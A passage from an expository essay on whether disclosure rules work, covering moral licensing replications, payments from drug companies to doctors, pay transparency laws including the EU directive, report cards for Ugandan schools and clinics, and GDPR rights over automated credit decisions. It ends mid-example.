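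Re-running the experiments gives a more direct test. A large project called Many Labs 3 did reproduce the 2001 finding, but with a smaller effect. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, then tested the field as a whole. One of the co-authors was Don Moore, who had helped run the coin-jar experiment and whose doctoral students, with those of a colleague, carried out the replications. They drew studies at random from the published literature, registered their methods in advance and used samples two and a half times the size of the originals. This produced 25 findings to compare:

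| Outcome | Original studies | Replications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing (good behaviour, then worse) | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency (good behaviour, then more of it) | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% represents two findings, one of which was only marginally significant. The typical original study had a 59% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported, but only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size found in the replication. All the replications took place online, and attitudes may have changed since some of the original studies, so the replications do not rule out licensing in all settings.

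*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) offers a possible reason for the failures. It pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and corrected for publication bias. Licensing remained when other people were observing the participants (an effect of 0.51) and disappeared when nobody was (−0.01). Participants in online studies usually act alone. An adviser who discloses to a client always has an audience, so licensing may be more likely there than the audit suggests. But this pattern comes from comparing existing studies, which also differ in other ways, so it needs to be tested in a large experiment.

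Most of the backfire research survives these doubts. Advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure in the coin-jar, house and dot experiments and in Sah's replication, whatever the reason. Clients are thought to discount that advice too little because of anchoring and a lack of knowledge, and to feel pressure to comply because of politeness. The audit weakens the explanation that disclosing is a good deed that earns advisers moral credit. Cain and colleagues' version relies more on advisers having an excuse, that the client has been warned, while the audit's experiments involved acts such as recalling a good deed or choosing a green product. The excuse explanation still has a little evidence of its own.

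The coin-jar results do not show that a company will behave worse in other respects because publishing its figures makes its managers feel virtuous. This claim depends the most on general moral licensing, and the replication record gives little reason to expect the effect.

### Payments from drug companies to doctors

American medicine has tested disclosure on a large scale. A 2007 survey found that 94% of doctors had some financial relationship with a drug company, most often gifts such as meals. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 required companies to report what they give doctors, including items worth as little as about $10, and the government publishes the reports in a searchable database called Open Payments. Because the disclosure comes from a third party rather than the doctor, it should put less pressure on patients to follow the doctor's advice.

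Deck and Tracy cite research by Guo and colleagues, who found that the act barely changed the average payment, but that companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In a hypothetical case, a company pays ten doctors $100 each. Once the payments become public, five doctors refuse them and the company pays the other five $200 each. The average across all ten is still $100.

State disclosure laws had a similar effect. A study by Chen and colleagues, also cited by Deck and Tracy, found that in states that published payments, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Some doctors with little to lose by refusing may have decided, like the advisers in the dot experiment, that a small payment was not worth having published. For doctors with larger payments, publication may have mattered less, or companies may have concentrated their spending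 on those still willing to accept it. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the payment figures alone.

The evidence on prescribing comes from Massachusetts, which had its own disclosure law. Guo and Sriram found that the law reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. If doctors had only stopped favouring the brands whose makers paid them, generic prescriptions should have risen. The fall in both suggests that doctors prescribed more cautiously, which is good if the drugs were unnecessary but harmful if patients needed them. This is evidence that disclosure can change doctors' conduct, but it concerns one state's law, not the federal database.

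Few patients seem to use the payment data. In one study described by Sah, only 8% of participants could find their own doctor's entry on a website run by the news organisation ProPublica, which republishes payment records. In surveys, most patients say they would want to know if their doctor had received a gift of more than $100 and that it would undermine their trust.

Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, tested what happens when disclosures do reach patients. In a trial of just over 1,900 patients, the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, sent some of them letters before their appointments, naming doctors with industry ties worth $20,000 or more. The others got the usual appointment letter. The disclosure letters followed most of the advice from the earlier experiments: they came from the hospital,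 arrived early and used wording the researchers had tested on patients.

Afterwards, 57% of the patients who were sent a disclosure knew about their doctor's ties. They trusted the doctor and the hospital as much as the other patients did, and were no more likely to miss or cancel an appointment. Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of the doctor. The action cycle stopped after patients had seen the information and, as far as the researchers could tell, understood it. Sah argues that people who are ill find it hard to look for another doctor, which gives them a reason to keep trusting their own.

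## Pay transparency and workers' bargaining power

Most patients did nothing when they learned about their doctor's industry ties, but employees who learn that a colleague earns more for the same job can ask for a raise. Legislators have therefore expected pay disclosure to strengthen workers and narrow the gap between men's and women's pay. The gap has narrowed in several places, but often because men's pay grew more slowly, and average pay has sometimes ended up lower than it would have been without disclosure.

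### What the rules reveal, and to whom

A salary range in a job advertisement mainly helps the applicant. She can skip jobs that pay too little, and she learns what the employer expects to pay before she has to name a figure. She also has leverage, because she hasn't accepted the job and can apply elsewhere. Some laws also forbid employers to ask what she earns now, since basing an offer on her current pay could carry an old underpayment into the new job.

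A company's gender pay gap report shows the difference between men's and women's average pay. An individual woman can learn little from it about whether she is underpaid. An airline with mostly male pilots and mostly female cabin crew will report a large gap even if it pays everyone in the same job equally. The report is more useful to journalists, unions and regulators, who can press the company as a whole.

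A right to learn what colleagues earn gives a worker evidence to support a request for a raise or a discrimination claim. In *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (2021; published in *Econometrica* in 2023), Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson cite research in which people who knew their colleagues' pay were 5.7 percentage points (24%) more likely to have negotiated since starting their contract. But Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson argue that the employer also gains leverage, usually more than the worker does.

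### Gender gaps in Denmark and Britain

A 2006 Danish law required firms to provide pay statistics broken down by sex. In *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2022) used government records linking employees to employers to compare firms the law covered with firms it did not. The gender pay gap fell by 2 percentage points, or 13% of its earlier level.

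Most of the narrowing in the pay gap came from slower growth in men's pay, and the firms' total wage bill fell. At a hypothetical firm, men earn 200 kroner an hour and women 170, a gap of 15%. Without the law, both would get a 4% raise, to 208 and 176.80. With the law, women still get 4% but men get only 1.6%, to about 203. The gap narrows to 13%, but compared with no law, men earn about 5 kroner an hour less and women earn the same.

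The law made pay more equal between men and women, but it did much less to raise women's pay. At American listed companies, by contrast, publishing executives' pay seems to have raised it.

Britain has required large employers to publish their mean and median gender pay gaps since 2017. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson compare nine studies from five countries, including two of the British rule, one by Blundell and one by Duchini and colleagues. In six of the nine, men's wages within firms fell by more than women's. The Danish pattern is therefore not unique to Denmark, although the rules studied differ a good deal.

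### Why an employer may refuse the first raise

In a simple example of the bargaining argument, ten people work in a warehouse for $20 an hour, and each brings the employer $26 an hour. One has an offer of $23 elsewhere and asks her boss to match it.

If pay is secret, matching the offer costs the employer $3 an hour, while losing her would cost the $6 an hour it makes on her work. It agrees, and average pay rises to

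(9 × 20 + 23) ÷ 10 = $20.30.

Suppose ten workers each earn $20 an hour and one gets an offer of $23 elsewhere. If they can all see each other's pay, the other nine will ask for $23 too. Matching the offer would then cost the employer 10 × $3 = $30 an hour, while losing the worker would cost it $6 an hour, so it refuses. The worker either leaves or stays at $20, and average pay stays at $20.

Pay transparency also makes an employer's refusal to give a raise easier to believe. When pay is secret, a worker may think that "I can't afford it" is a bluff and push harder. When pay is public, she can see that a raise for her means a raise for everyone, so she may not ask at all. New recruits also ask for less at the start, because they expect to find out soon what the job can pay and to catch up later. But by then the employer has lowered the most it will pay anyone.

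The outcome depends on how many workers could leave. If six of the ten had offers of $23, the employer would lose $36 an hour by refusing all six a raise, and would do better to raise everyone's pay.

Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson formalise the argument in a model in which the employer sets a private ceiling on wages and each worker names a wage. Those who ask for more than the ceiling don't get the job. The employer's effective bargaining power is

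Ω = k + (1 − k) × Λ × P,

where k is the employer's bargaining power if pay is secret, Λ is the chance that a worker sees colleagues' pay, and P is the chance that a worker who has seen it renegotiates. Ω is also the chance that a hired worker ends up earning the ceiling wage. That sounds good for workers, but an employer that expects to pay nearly everyone the ceiling will set a lower one.

Suppose half of the workers who see their colleagues' pay renegotiate (P = 0.5), and a new law raises the chance of seeing it from 0.1 to 0.6. Ω rises from 0.24 to 0.44 if workers start with strong individual bargaining power (k = 0.2), but only from 0.81 to 0.86 if they start with little (k = 0.8). In the model, transparency costs workers most where they had the most room to bargain individually. It also makes pay within a firm more equal, because the lowest-paid workers gain the most from learning what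 others earn.

Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson argue that most employers try to keep pay secret, even though openness would help them, because they can't credibly promise it. An employer would like applicants to believe that they will see everyone's pay, because they would then ask for less. Once it has hired them, it does better by hiding the figures to avoid requests for raises. Applicants expect this and ignore the promise. A legal duty to disclose makes the promise believable, as it does for company accounts, but here the employer, which has to disclose, is the one that benefits.

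An earlier paper, *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market* (Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen, 2019), tested the idea in online markets for low-skill temporary jobs. It found that wages were more equal but lower where pay was more transparent. In an online field experiment, transparency raised employers' profits by 27%. Temporary online work is very different from a permanent job alongside colleagues, so the evidence from ordinary employment matters more.

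### American laws on talking about pay

Since 1935, federal law has protected American workers who discuss their pay, but it doesn't provide for punitive damages and gives employers little reason to comply. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia have passed stronger laws since 2004 that bar employers from punishing workers who reveal their own pay or ask about a colleague's. These laws impose fines or punitive damages, and the state laws also let workers sue.

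State laws protecting workers' right to discuss their pay led fewer employers to ban these conversations. In two national surveys, in 2010 and 2017–18, the share of private-sector workers who said their employer banned talking about pay fell from 33.2% to 9.9% in states that passed a law between the surveys, and from 24.2% to 18.6% in other states.

Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson used census survey data on full-time private-sector workers aged 25 to 54 from 2000 to 2016. They compared states that had passed a pay transparency law with states that passed one later. Wages in the two groups had moved together for six years beforehand. One year after a law passed, wages were 2.2% lower than they would otherwise have been, and by the third year they were 2.7% lower. Different versions of the calculation gave average falls of 1.6% to 2.3%. Average American wages were rising by about 2.8% a year, so few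 people would have seen their pay cut, and the fall was roughly equivalent to missing most of one annual raise.

The researchers estimate that changes in who was working, such as more low-paid people finding jobs, account for less than a third of the fall in average wages. Employment rose by about 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from no change.

The size of the effect raises some doubt. Relative to other states, the laws freed about 18% of workers from a ban on discussing pay. If the laws affected only those workers' workplaces, wages there must have fallen by about 10% to lower the average by 1.8%. Either the laws also encouraged people to discuss pay where no ban existed, or the estimate includes the effect of something else that changed in those states. A stricter statistical test, suited to the small number of states, also gave less precise results.

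The differences between groups of workers fit the bargaining explanation:

| Group | Estimated change in wages | Largest fall the data allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers with a four-year degree | 3.2% fall | |
| Workers without one | Negligible | 2.7% |
| Occupations with below-median union membership | 2.5% fall | |
| Occupations with above-median union membership | Negligible | 1.7% |

Graduates are about 1.5 times as likely as other workers to bargain over pay. Many people without degrees receive a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so they have no individual bargaining power for transparency to weaken. The evidence for this group is imprecise, however. It doesn't rule out a fall in pay of up to 2.7%, a range that includes the average effect for all workers. The union comparison is more precise but uses a weak measure of unionisation. The median union membership rate was only 7%, so an occupation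 could count as highly unionised even if nine in ten of its workers were not in a union.

### Unions and posted wages

When a union negotiates a pay scale for everyone, the scale fixes what each job pays, so one worker's raise cannot set off the round of requests that the warehouse employer feared. Workers can be strong collectively while having almost no individual bargaining power, and in that case transparency leaves average wages unchanged in the model.

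The nine-study comparison gives some support for this. Disclosure rules lowered average wages by about 2% where union coverage was low and had little or no effect where it was high. For every 10 points less coverage, wages were 0.18 percentage points lower after a rule took effect. By that estimate, a rule would lower wages by about 1.1 points more in a labour market with 20% coverage than in one with 80%. The estimate rests on only nine studies, and heavily unionised countries differ from others in many ways.

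A wage that the employer posts and won't negotiate works similarly. Everyone already knows what the job pays, so disclosing it changes nothing. The effect of an advertised range depends on its width. Applicants learn almost nothing from a range of $40,000 to $120,000. A narrow range with a firm upper limit leaves little to bargain over, and it lets applicants compare employers before they apply. The basic model leaves out this form of competition because it has only one employer.

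Yanatma's *Pay transparency* reports that 56% of British job advertisements included pay in March 2026, compared with 48% in the Netherlands, 43% in France, 17% in Spain and 12% in Germany, according to figures from the hiring site Indeed. The British share had fallen from 65% in May 2025, while Italy's had risen from 23% to 36%.

### The EU Pay Transparency Directive

The European Union adopted all three kinds of rule in a single directive in 2023, and gave member states until 7 June 2026 to write it into national law. Women in the EU earn 11.1% less per hour than men, a gap that has barely changed in a decade, according to Kiorri and Yilmaz, in *Which EU countries fight pay gaps?*

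Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* lists the directive's main requirements. Employers must tell applicants the starting pay or range, and may not ask about their pay history. Workers can request their own pay level and the average pay, by sex, of people doing the same work or work of equal value, and the employer must answer within two months. Contracts may not stop workers from revealing their pay.

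Employers with at least 150 workers must publish their first gender pay gap report in 2027. Those with 250 or more then report every year, and the rest every three years. States can let employers with 100 to 149 workers wait until 2031. If a report shows a gap of at least 5% in any category of workers, the employer must carry out a joint pay assessment unless it justifies the gap on neutral grounds or remedies it within six months. Workers who prove discrimination can claim uncapped compensation, and the burden of proof shifts towards the employer.

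These follow-up duties make the directive more than a publication rule. Because of the 5% trigger, the reported gap can have consequences even if no customer, journalist or employee reads it. But an employer can get below 5% by holding down men's pay, as in Denmark. The European Trade Union Confederation estimates that failing to implement the directive would cost women at least €4.8 billion a year, but that estimate holds only if closing the gap raises women's pay.

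Four states met the deadline: Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia, according to Trusaic's *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, a monitor run by a pay-equity software company. The trade union confederation counted only three, because it considered Malta's rules partial, as Delpero, in *Only three European countries meet deadline for new pay transparency rules*, reported. Greece passed its law in July, though its main duties began on 1 November, and Spain's took effect on 19 November. On 20 November, Deloitte's tracker showed the following:

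| Position | States |
| --- | --- |
| Law in force | Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovakia, Spain |
| Law adopted but not yet in force | Finland |
| Some duties or some employers covered | Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Estonia, Poland |
| Bill before parliament | Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Netherlands, Romania |
| Draft not yet before parliament | Croatia, Cyprus, Latvia, Portugal |
| No published text, or no bill | Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Luxembourg, Slovenia, Sweden |

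Some of the delay is deliberate. Sweden's government had a complete draft by February 2026, but said in March that it did not intend to submit the draft to parliament and wanted the EU to reopen the directive. Estonia's economy minister said the country would rather pay a fine than add to the burden on businesses, and Estonia has adopted only the rules on recruitment.

The European Commission can take late states to court, but it has been slow to start. *Gender Pay Transparency Directive* (Davies, 2026) reports that the Commission said on 22 July that it expected full compliance. That month the Commission also sent formal warnings over 15 directives (European Commission, *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*). The pay directive was not among them, although several of the 15 had later deadlines. *EU targets majority of member states for missed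 deadlines on key reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026) does not mention it in describing the September round of warnings either.

Even the six states with laws in force offer workers different amounts of leverage. A Maltese employer must answer a request for pay information within eight days, and a Lithuanian one within a month. Greek employers face fines of €300 to €50,000 for each breach. Italy attaches no fine to the transparency duties themselves, so an employer that ignores them risks a penalty only if someone establishes discrimination. Spain requires reports from employers with 50 or more workers, half the directive's threshold.

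In most of these states, the first reports are due in June 2027. Lithuania's will follow in March 2028, and its social insurance authority will calculate the gaps from monthly payroll data. This will leave employers less room to choose a flattering method and let researchers check whether a narrower gap came from higher pay for women or lower pay for men.

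## Report cards for schools and clinics in Uganda

In the mid-1990s Uganda's central government paid a grant for every primary-school pupil to cover costs other than wages. Most schools received none of it, because the local officials and politicians who were supposed to pass it on kept it. Parents had less leverage than the workers in the pay studies, who could threaten to take another job. Most lived in the countryside and had little choice of school. Researchers have since tested in Uganda whether information helps people in that position, and the same question will arise for people who lose leverage to AI.

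### The newspaper campaign

Researchers found that school grants in Uganda were being stolen only by asking the schools, because the central accounts showed the money leaving on time. Reinikka and Svensson, in *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling*, report that in 1995 the average school received 24% of its grant and the median school received nothing. Schools in poorer communities lost more. The government then began publishing how much it transferred to each district every month, in the national newspapers and their local-language editions. By 2001 the average school received 82% of its grant, although about 30% of schools still got less than two thirds of what the government owed them.

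To separate the campaign's effect from other changes, Reinikka and Svensson compared schools at different distances from a newspaper outlet. Head teachers closer to an outlet knew more about the grant's rules and payment dates, and the share of the grant that reached their schools rose more. A one-standard-deviation rise in a head teacher's knowledge increased that share by an estimated 44 percentage points. Enrolment also grew faster near newspaper outlets after the campaign started, but not between 1991 and 1995.

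Schools near a newspaper outlet are probably also nearer to towns and district offices, so another reform that reached those places first could look like an effect of the newspapers. The government did make other reforms, including abolishing primary-school fees in 1997, and the average school nearly doubled in size between 1995 and 2001.

Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, argues that such policies explain part of the fall in corruption. He also calculates that the real value of the diverted money fell by only 12% in six years. That is compatible with the fall in the diverted share, from 76% to 18%, if the total grant was growing. On those figures it must have grown by a factor of

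0.88 × 76 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.7.

Officials may have kept taking almost as much money from a much larger total. That would make the campaign less impressive, but it doesn't explain why schools with better-informed head teachers gained more than others. Hubbard also suggests that the campaign became less effective over time.

A replication, *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, confirmed that the campaign reduced the diversion of grants. It confirmed the rise in enrolment only when using a more accurate measure from the final version of the original study, *The power of information in public services* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2011). It did not support the claim that pupils learned more as a result.

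### The first clinic trial

Svensson and Martina Björkman then tested a similar idea in health care. Their trial, published in 2009 as *Power to the People*, covered 50 rural public clinics in nine districts. About half the staff at such clinics were absent on a typical day, and patients waited more than two hours on average.

At 25 randomly chosen clinics, local people received a report card on the clinic's performance and met to discuss it. They then met with the staff, and together they agreed on a plan for who would do what. After a year, deaths among children under five were 26% lower around these clinics than around the other 25. Infant deaths were 32% lower, and the clinics saw 20% more outpatients.

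These figures are based on a small number of deaths. The comparison areas had 34.1 deaths per 1,000 child-years in 2005, and the researchers surveyed about 100 young children around each clinic. That implies roughly 85 deaths a year across 25 areas, so a 26% cut is about 22 deaths. But *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017) found child deaths still 23% lower more than four years after the programme began, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

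Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues also ran a cheaper version at 13 other clinics, with the meetings and the plan but no report card, and it had little effect. These plans mostly asked higher authorities and charities for more support, while the plans made with a report card dealt with absent staff, opening hours and waiting times. The researchers think the figures helped people tell what the staff could control from what they couldn't. The cheaper trial was small, however, and could reliably detect a fall in child deaths only if it was at least 40%. Still, the two versions differed significantly on several outcomes.

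### A larger trial in the same country

In 2014 a group of charities began a programme modelled as closely as possible on the 2009 one. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports the results from 187 clinics in 16 districts and a panel of 7,288 households. The report cards compared each clinic with the district average, and local artists drew visual aids for people who could not read. About 100 people came to the typical community meeting.

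Twenty months later the programme had not reduced child deaths, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even very small effects on deaths, other measures of health or the use of clinics. Care improved slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a clinic from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Patients were a little more satisfied, and the clinics were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs.

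Citizens do not seem to have caused these gains. They monitored the clinics no more closely than before, and clinic staff felt no more pressure. On two of the seven measures of monitoring and pressure, the clinics in the programme did significantly worse. Raffler and colleagues conclude that the programme changed health workers' behaviour directly, perhaps because they felt watched or learned that their clinic lagged behind others.

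They attribute the difference from the 2009 result mainly to Uganda's progress in the meantime. The table shows five of the six health trials they compare and leaves out one in India, whose results the paper reports inconsistently.

| Country and starting year | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births at the start | More citizen pressure? | More use of clinics? | Better care? | Fewer child deaths? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
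| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | No | Not reported |

Child deaths fell only where they had been very common and the programme brought more people to the clinics. Only the 2004 trial found more citizen pressure, the effect that all these programmes were meant to produce. The pattern in child deaths comes from comparing a few countries that differ in many ways, but the 2014 trial gives it some support, since deaths fell significantly in the areas that had recorded any at the start. Recording any deaths is a rough guide to need, because the survey covered about 40 households per clinic, so some areas would have recorded none by chance.

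### Villages in Indonesia and Tanzania

The trials in the last two rows belong to the Transparency for Development project, whose investigators included Archon Fung, co-author of *Full Disclosure*. *Can transparency and accountability programs improve health?* (Arkedis, Creighton and colleagues, 2021) describes both trials. In each country the researchers offered the programme to 100 villages and compared them with 100 others. In each village offered the programme, a facilitator gave about 15 volunteers figures on local care for mothers and newborns, told them what other communities had tried and helped them plan their own actions. The volunteers got no money, authority or introductions to officials.

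The volunteers completed at least one action in 87% of villages, such as teaching neighbours about the benefits of giving birth in a clinic, but interviews suggested that they achieved their aim in only about 45%. A year and a half later, volunteers could name a tangible improvement in 41% of the Indonesian villages and 30% of the Tanzanian ones. On average, the programme had no significant effect on care or on infants' health.

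The Transparency for Development Project (2021) classified more than 1,100 of the planned actions. Only 26% aimed to make an official or a health worker fix something that was their responsibility, and 91% were cooperative rather than confrontational. The comparison villages, which had been through earlier development programmes, were also doing many of the same activities.

### Telling voters about their politicians

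Citizens can also put pressure on the politicians responsible for a service. Researchers call this the long route to accountability, and direct pressure on a school or clinic the short route. The largest test of the long route is the Metaketa initiative, in which independent teams planned seven randomised trials in six countries to a common design. The teams gave voters information about their politicians' performance before an election. Thad Dunning and colleagues reported in 2019 that, pooled across countries, the information had no overall effect on how people voted or whether they voted. The teams had committed to the pooled analysis in advance, so they could not pick out the favourable results afterwards.

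In a longer experiment in Uganda, a local organisation published yearly scorecards on district politicians between the 2011 and 2016 elections and took the scorecards of a randomly chosen group to their constituents. Those politicians did their jobs better, but only in competitive seats, and public services did not improve. EGAP's *Strengthening Local Political Accountability Through Information in Uganda*, a brief from the research network that ran the Metaketa trials, advises publishing early, while a politician can still improve and a challenger can still decide to stand. It defines a competitive seat as one with a winning margin of up to about 22 points. According to Raffler and colleagues, the average margin for Ugandan district councillors in 2011 was 38 points, so the typical seat was too safe for the scorecards to have an effect.

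### Does information need leverage behind it?

This record is typical. In *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*, Kosack and Fung (2014) found that for every success like Uganda's, there was another case in which transparency had no effect or provoked a backlash that protected officials from scrutiny.

Jonathan Fox's influential *Social Accountability* (2015) distinguishes tactical programmes from strategic ones. A tactical programme gives local people information and assumes that they will organise and that officials will respond. A strategic programme also makes it easier for people to organise, and strengthens the parts of government that can act on their complaints. Fox argues that citizens' voice needs "teeth", meaning the power to impose consequences. Most field experiments test tactical programmes, so he does not conclude from their weak results that citizen pressure is ineffective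 in general.

The Ugandan clinics fit this account. The local health committee can monitor a clinic but cannot punish its staff, and only district authorities can suspend or dismiss them. Care is officially free, so a clinic loses no fee when a patient goes elsewhere. Raffler and colleagues suggest that people may not bother to monitor workers they cannot punish.

Experiments in schools support the same conclusion. In Kenya, telling parents that their children's schools were doing badly did not improve the schools. Pupils learned significantly more when another Kenyan programme trained school committees to assess teachers on short contracts and gave them a say in renewing those contracts. In Pakistan, report cards raised test scores in villages where parents could compare several public and private schools.

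Atiku, Okoh and Olakotan (2026), in *The Contingent Payoff of Transparency*, reviewed 49 studies related to health services and turned Fox's idea into a formula:

Impact = T × max(V, E) × C

Here T is the amount of disclosure, V the strength of citizens' voice, E the strength of enforcement, and C the local conditions. If V and E are both zero, more disclosure achieves nothing. The formula is an illustration, and nobody has estimated it from data. It also risks circularity, because people may be tempted to decide that voice was weak once they know a programme failed. The larger Ugandan trial had the public meetings and joint plans that count as voice, and a reader who didn't know the result might have rated its voice as strong.

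Supporters of disclosure can reply that people who read the information don't need leverage themselves if they can use it to recruit allies who have it. American community groups did this with lending data when regulators had to approve a bank merger. In the larger Ugandan trial, care improved nearly twice as much where local government officials attended the meetings. The officials had authority over the staff, but they chose whether to attend, so the clinics they visited may have differed in other ways.

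The Transparency for Development Project deliberately sought allies. In pilots in Ghana, Sierra Leone and Malawi, its partners found a sympathetic "government champion" and then arranged for the volunteers to meet that person.

| | Indonesia and Tanzania, no champion | Ghana and Sierra Leone | Malawi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions aimed at officials above village level | 8% | 57% | 20% |
| Communities where volunteers named a tangible improvement | 36% | 60% | 0% |
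| Communities where researchers confirmed one | 40% | 70% | 20% |

The champions in Ghana and Sierra Leone were district officers, while those in Malawi were traditional leaders, which may explain the difference. The pilots had no randomised comparison, so other differences between the countries could also explain it. The first column is more relevant to a disclosure law, because volunteers who had only information seldom approached anyone with power, even when only a higher official could fix the problem.

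Another reply is that people can use published facts as evidence for a later claim. The newspaper campaign supports this best, because a head teacher who knew how much the district had received, and when, could ask for a definite sum. In Indonesia, villagers who learned how much subsidised rice they were entitled to received 26% more subsidy. A clinic report card is weaker evidence, because staff can blame poor results on missing drugs or late funding, and patients can't easily check. Most of the clinic and village trials ended within about two years, too soon to observe claims made much later, so they don't settle the matter.

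Disclosure might also show scattered people that they share a problem. The comparison between clinic meetings with and without report cards gives some evidence of this, but later trials found little. In the larger Ugandan trial, fewer than 20% of households around the clinics had heard of the meetings, and residents felt no more responsible for monitoring their clinic than before. In Indonesia, the share of volunteers who felt able to improve their community rose from 40% to almost 70%. In Tanzania, 60% of the volunteers who were optimistic about the programme at first became sceptical. Other residents in both countries felt no more able to bring about change.

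People who recognise a shared problem may also try to solve it themselves. About 60% of the actions in the Indonesian and Tanzanian villages were aimed at other members of the community. Radio broadcasts in Benin improved children's education because parents invested more in it, while the government did no more than before. IGC's *Transparency who does it hold accountable* warns that this kind of information can relieve officials of their responsibilities. Parents with nothing to spare cannot respond as those in Benin did.

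### Who uses published ratings

The clinic programmes helped poorer places most, probably because facilitators took the information to people and explained it. When a rating is only published, users have to find it and act on it themselves, and better-off people are more likely to be able to do both.

David Figlio and Maurice Lucas, in *What's in a Grade?* (2004), found that after Florida began giving schools letter grades, homes in the areas of highly rated schools became more valuable, even after allowing for the test scores behind the grades. The effect was largest at first and shrank over time. A family that can afford to move can use the grades to choose a school, but its move helps raise house prices there for everyone else.

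In *Digitization and Divergence* (2019), Sharique Hasan and Anuj Kumar studied the spread of GreatSchools, a national school ratings website, between 2006 and 2015. They found that as the ratings became available, communities grew further apart in house prices, incomes and education levels. They conclude that richer and better-educated families were better able to use the ratings.

Poorer families do use ratings when they can. In *Information, School Choice, and Academic Achievement* (2008), Justine Hastings and Jeffrey Weinstein examined a district where families could apply to schools outside their neighbourhood. Lower-income parents who received test scores directly were more likely to choose a higher-scoring school, particularly if one was nearby, and children who attended such a school did better in tests.

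## Notice of automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to inform the people whose data they use, whereas school ratings mostly help people who look for them. A lender that lets software decide on loans must tell applicants so, explain the logic to any who ask, and usually let refused applicants have a person review their case.

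A bank's reply about an automated decision goes only to the applicant concerned. Anyone can compare restaurants' grades or factories' emissions, but the reply to one applicant reveals little about how the bank treats the others. Unless applicants pool the replies they receive, each can put pressure on the bank only by going elsewhere or making a legal claim.

### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a €6,000 loan. The bank's software buys a credit score from an outside agency and rejects her application within a minute.

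She should have had a notice before that. Article 13 requires the bank, when it collects her data, to state what it will use the data for, how long it will keep it and what rights she has. If the bank makes solely automated decisions (those without meaningful human involvement) that have legal or similarly significant effects, it must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for her. The agency did not collect the data from her, so Article 14 applies instead and requires much the same information within a month, or by the time the agency first passes her data on. Both notices describe the system in general, because nobody has refused her anything yet.

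After the refusal, she can send the bank and the agency an access request under Article 15. Each must reply free of charge within a month, or three if the request is complex. She is entitled to a copy of her data, the source of any data that did not come from her, and the logic of any solely automated decision. This is her first chance to learn why the bank refused her and to find mistakes, such as another person's missed payment recorded on her file.

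Article 22 gives a loan applicant the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision unless it is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it or she has explicitly consented. A bank would normally rely on the contract or her consent. In either case, it must let her give her side, contest the decision and have a person review it. She has no right to the loan, and the reviewer may refuse her again for the same reason.

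If the bank ignores her, she can sue or complain to the national data protection authority. The authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Who made the decision?

The bank may reply that it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency may reply that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. In that case neither would owe her an explanation.

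A lender in Germany turned a woman down after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, so she went to court.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap, because the lender does not have information about the logic behind the score and the credit agency would have no duty to provide it. They also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which binds a company even if nobody invokes it.

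The Court ruled that an agency cannot escape the rules just because another company sends the refusal. It did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score to be drawing "strongly" on it. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers found the score important but not usually decisive on its own. A refused applicant can't easily test that claim, since she doesn't know what else the bank considered. The Court left the German judges to decide whether Germany's law on credit scoring was a valid authorisation.

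### How much explanation is enough?

Lawyers had disagreed for years about whether the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of decisions in their own case. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in the preamble, which is not binding, and they read the binding articles as requiring just a general description of the system.

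The Court of Justice rejected the narrow reading in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow them. The judges suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the outcome.

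An invented scoring rule shows why that is more useful than the formula. An applicant starts with 500 points and gets 10 for each year at her address (up to five years), 60 if she has missed no payment in two years, and 1 for every €50 of monthly income above €1,000. The bank lends to people with at least 600. Our applicant has lived at her address for two years, has one missed payment on file and earns €2,500 a month, so her score is

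500 + 20 + 0 + 30 = 550.

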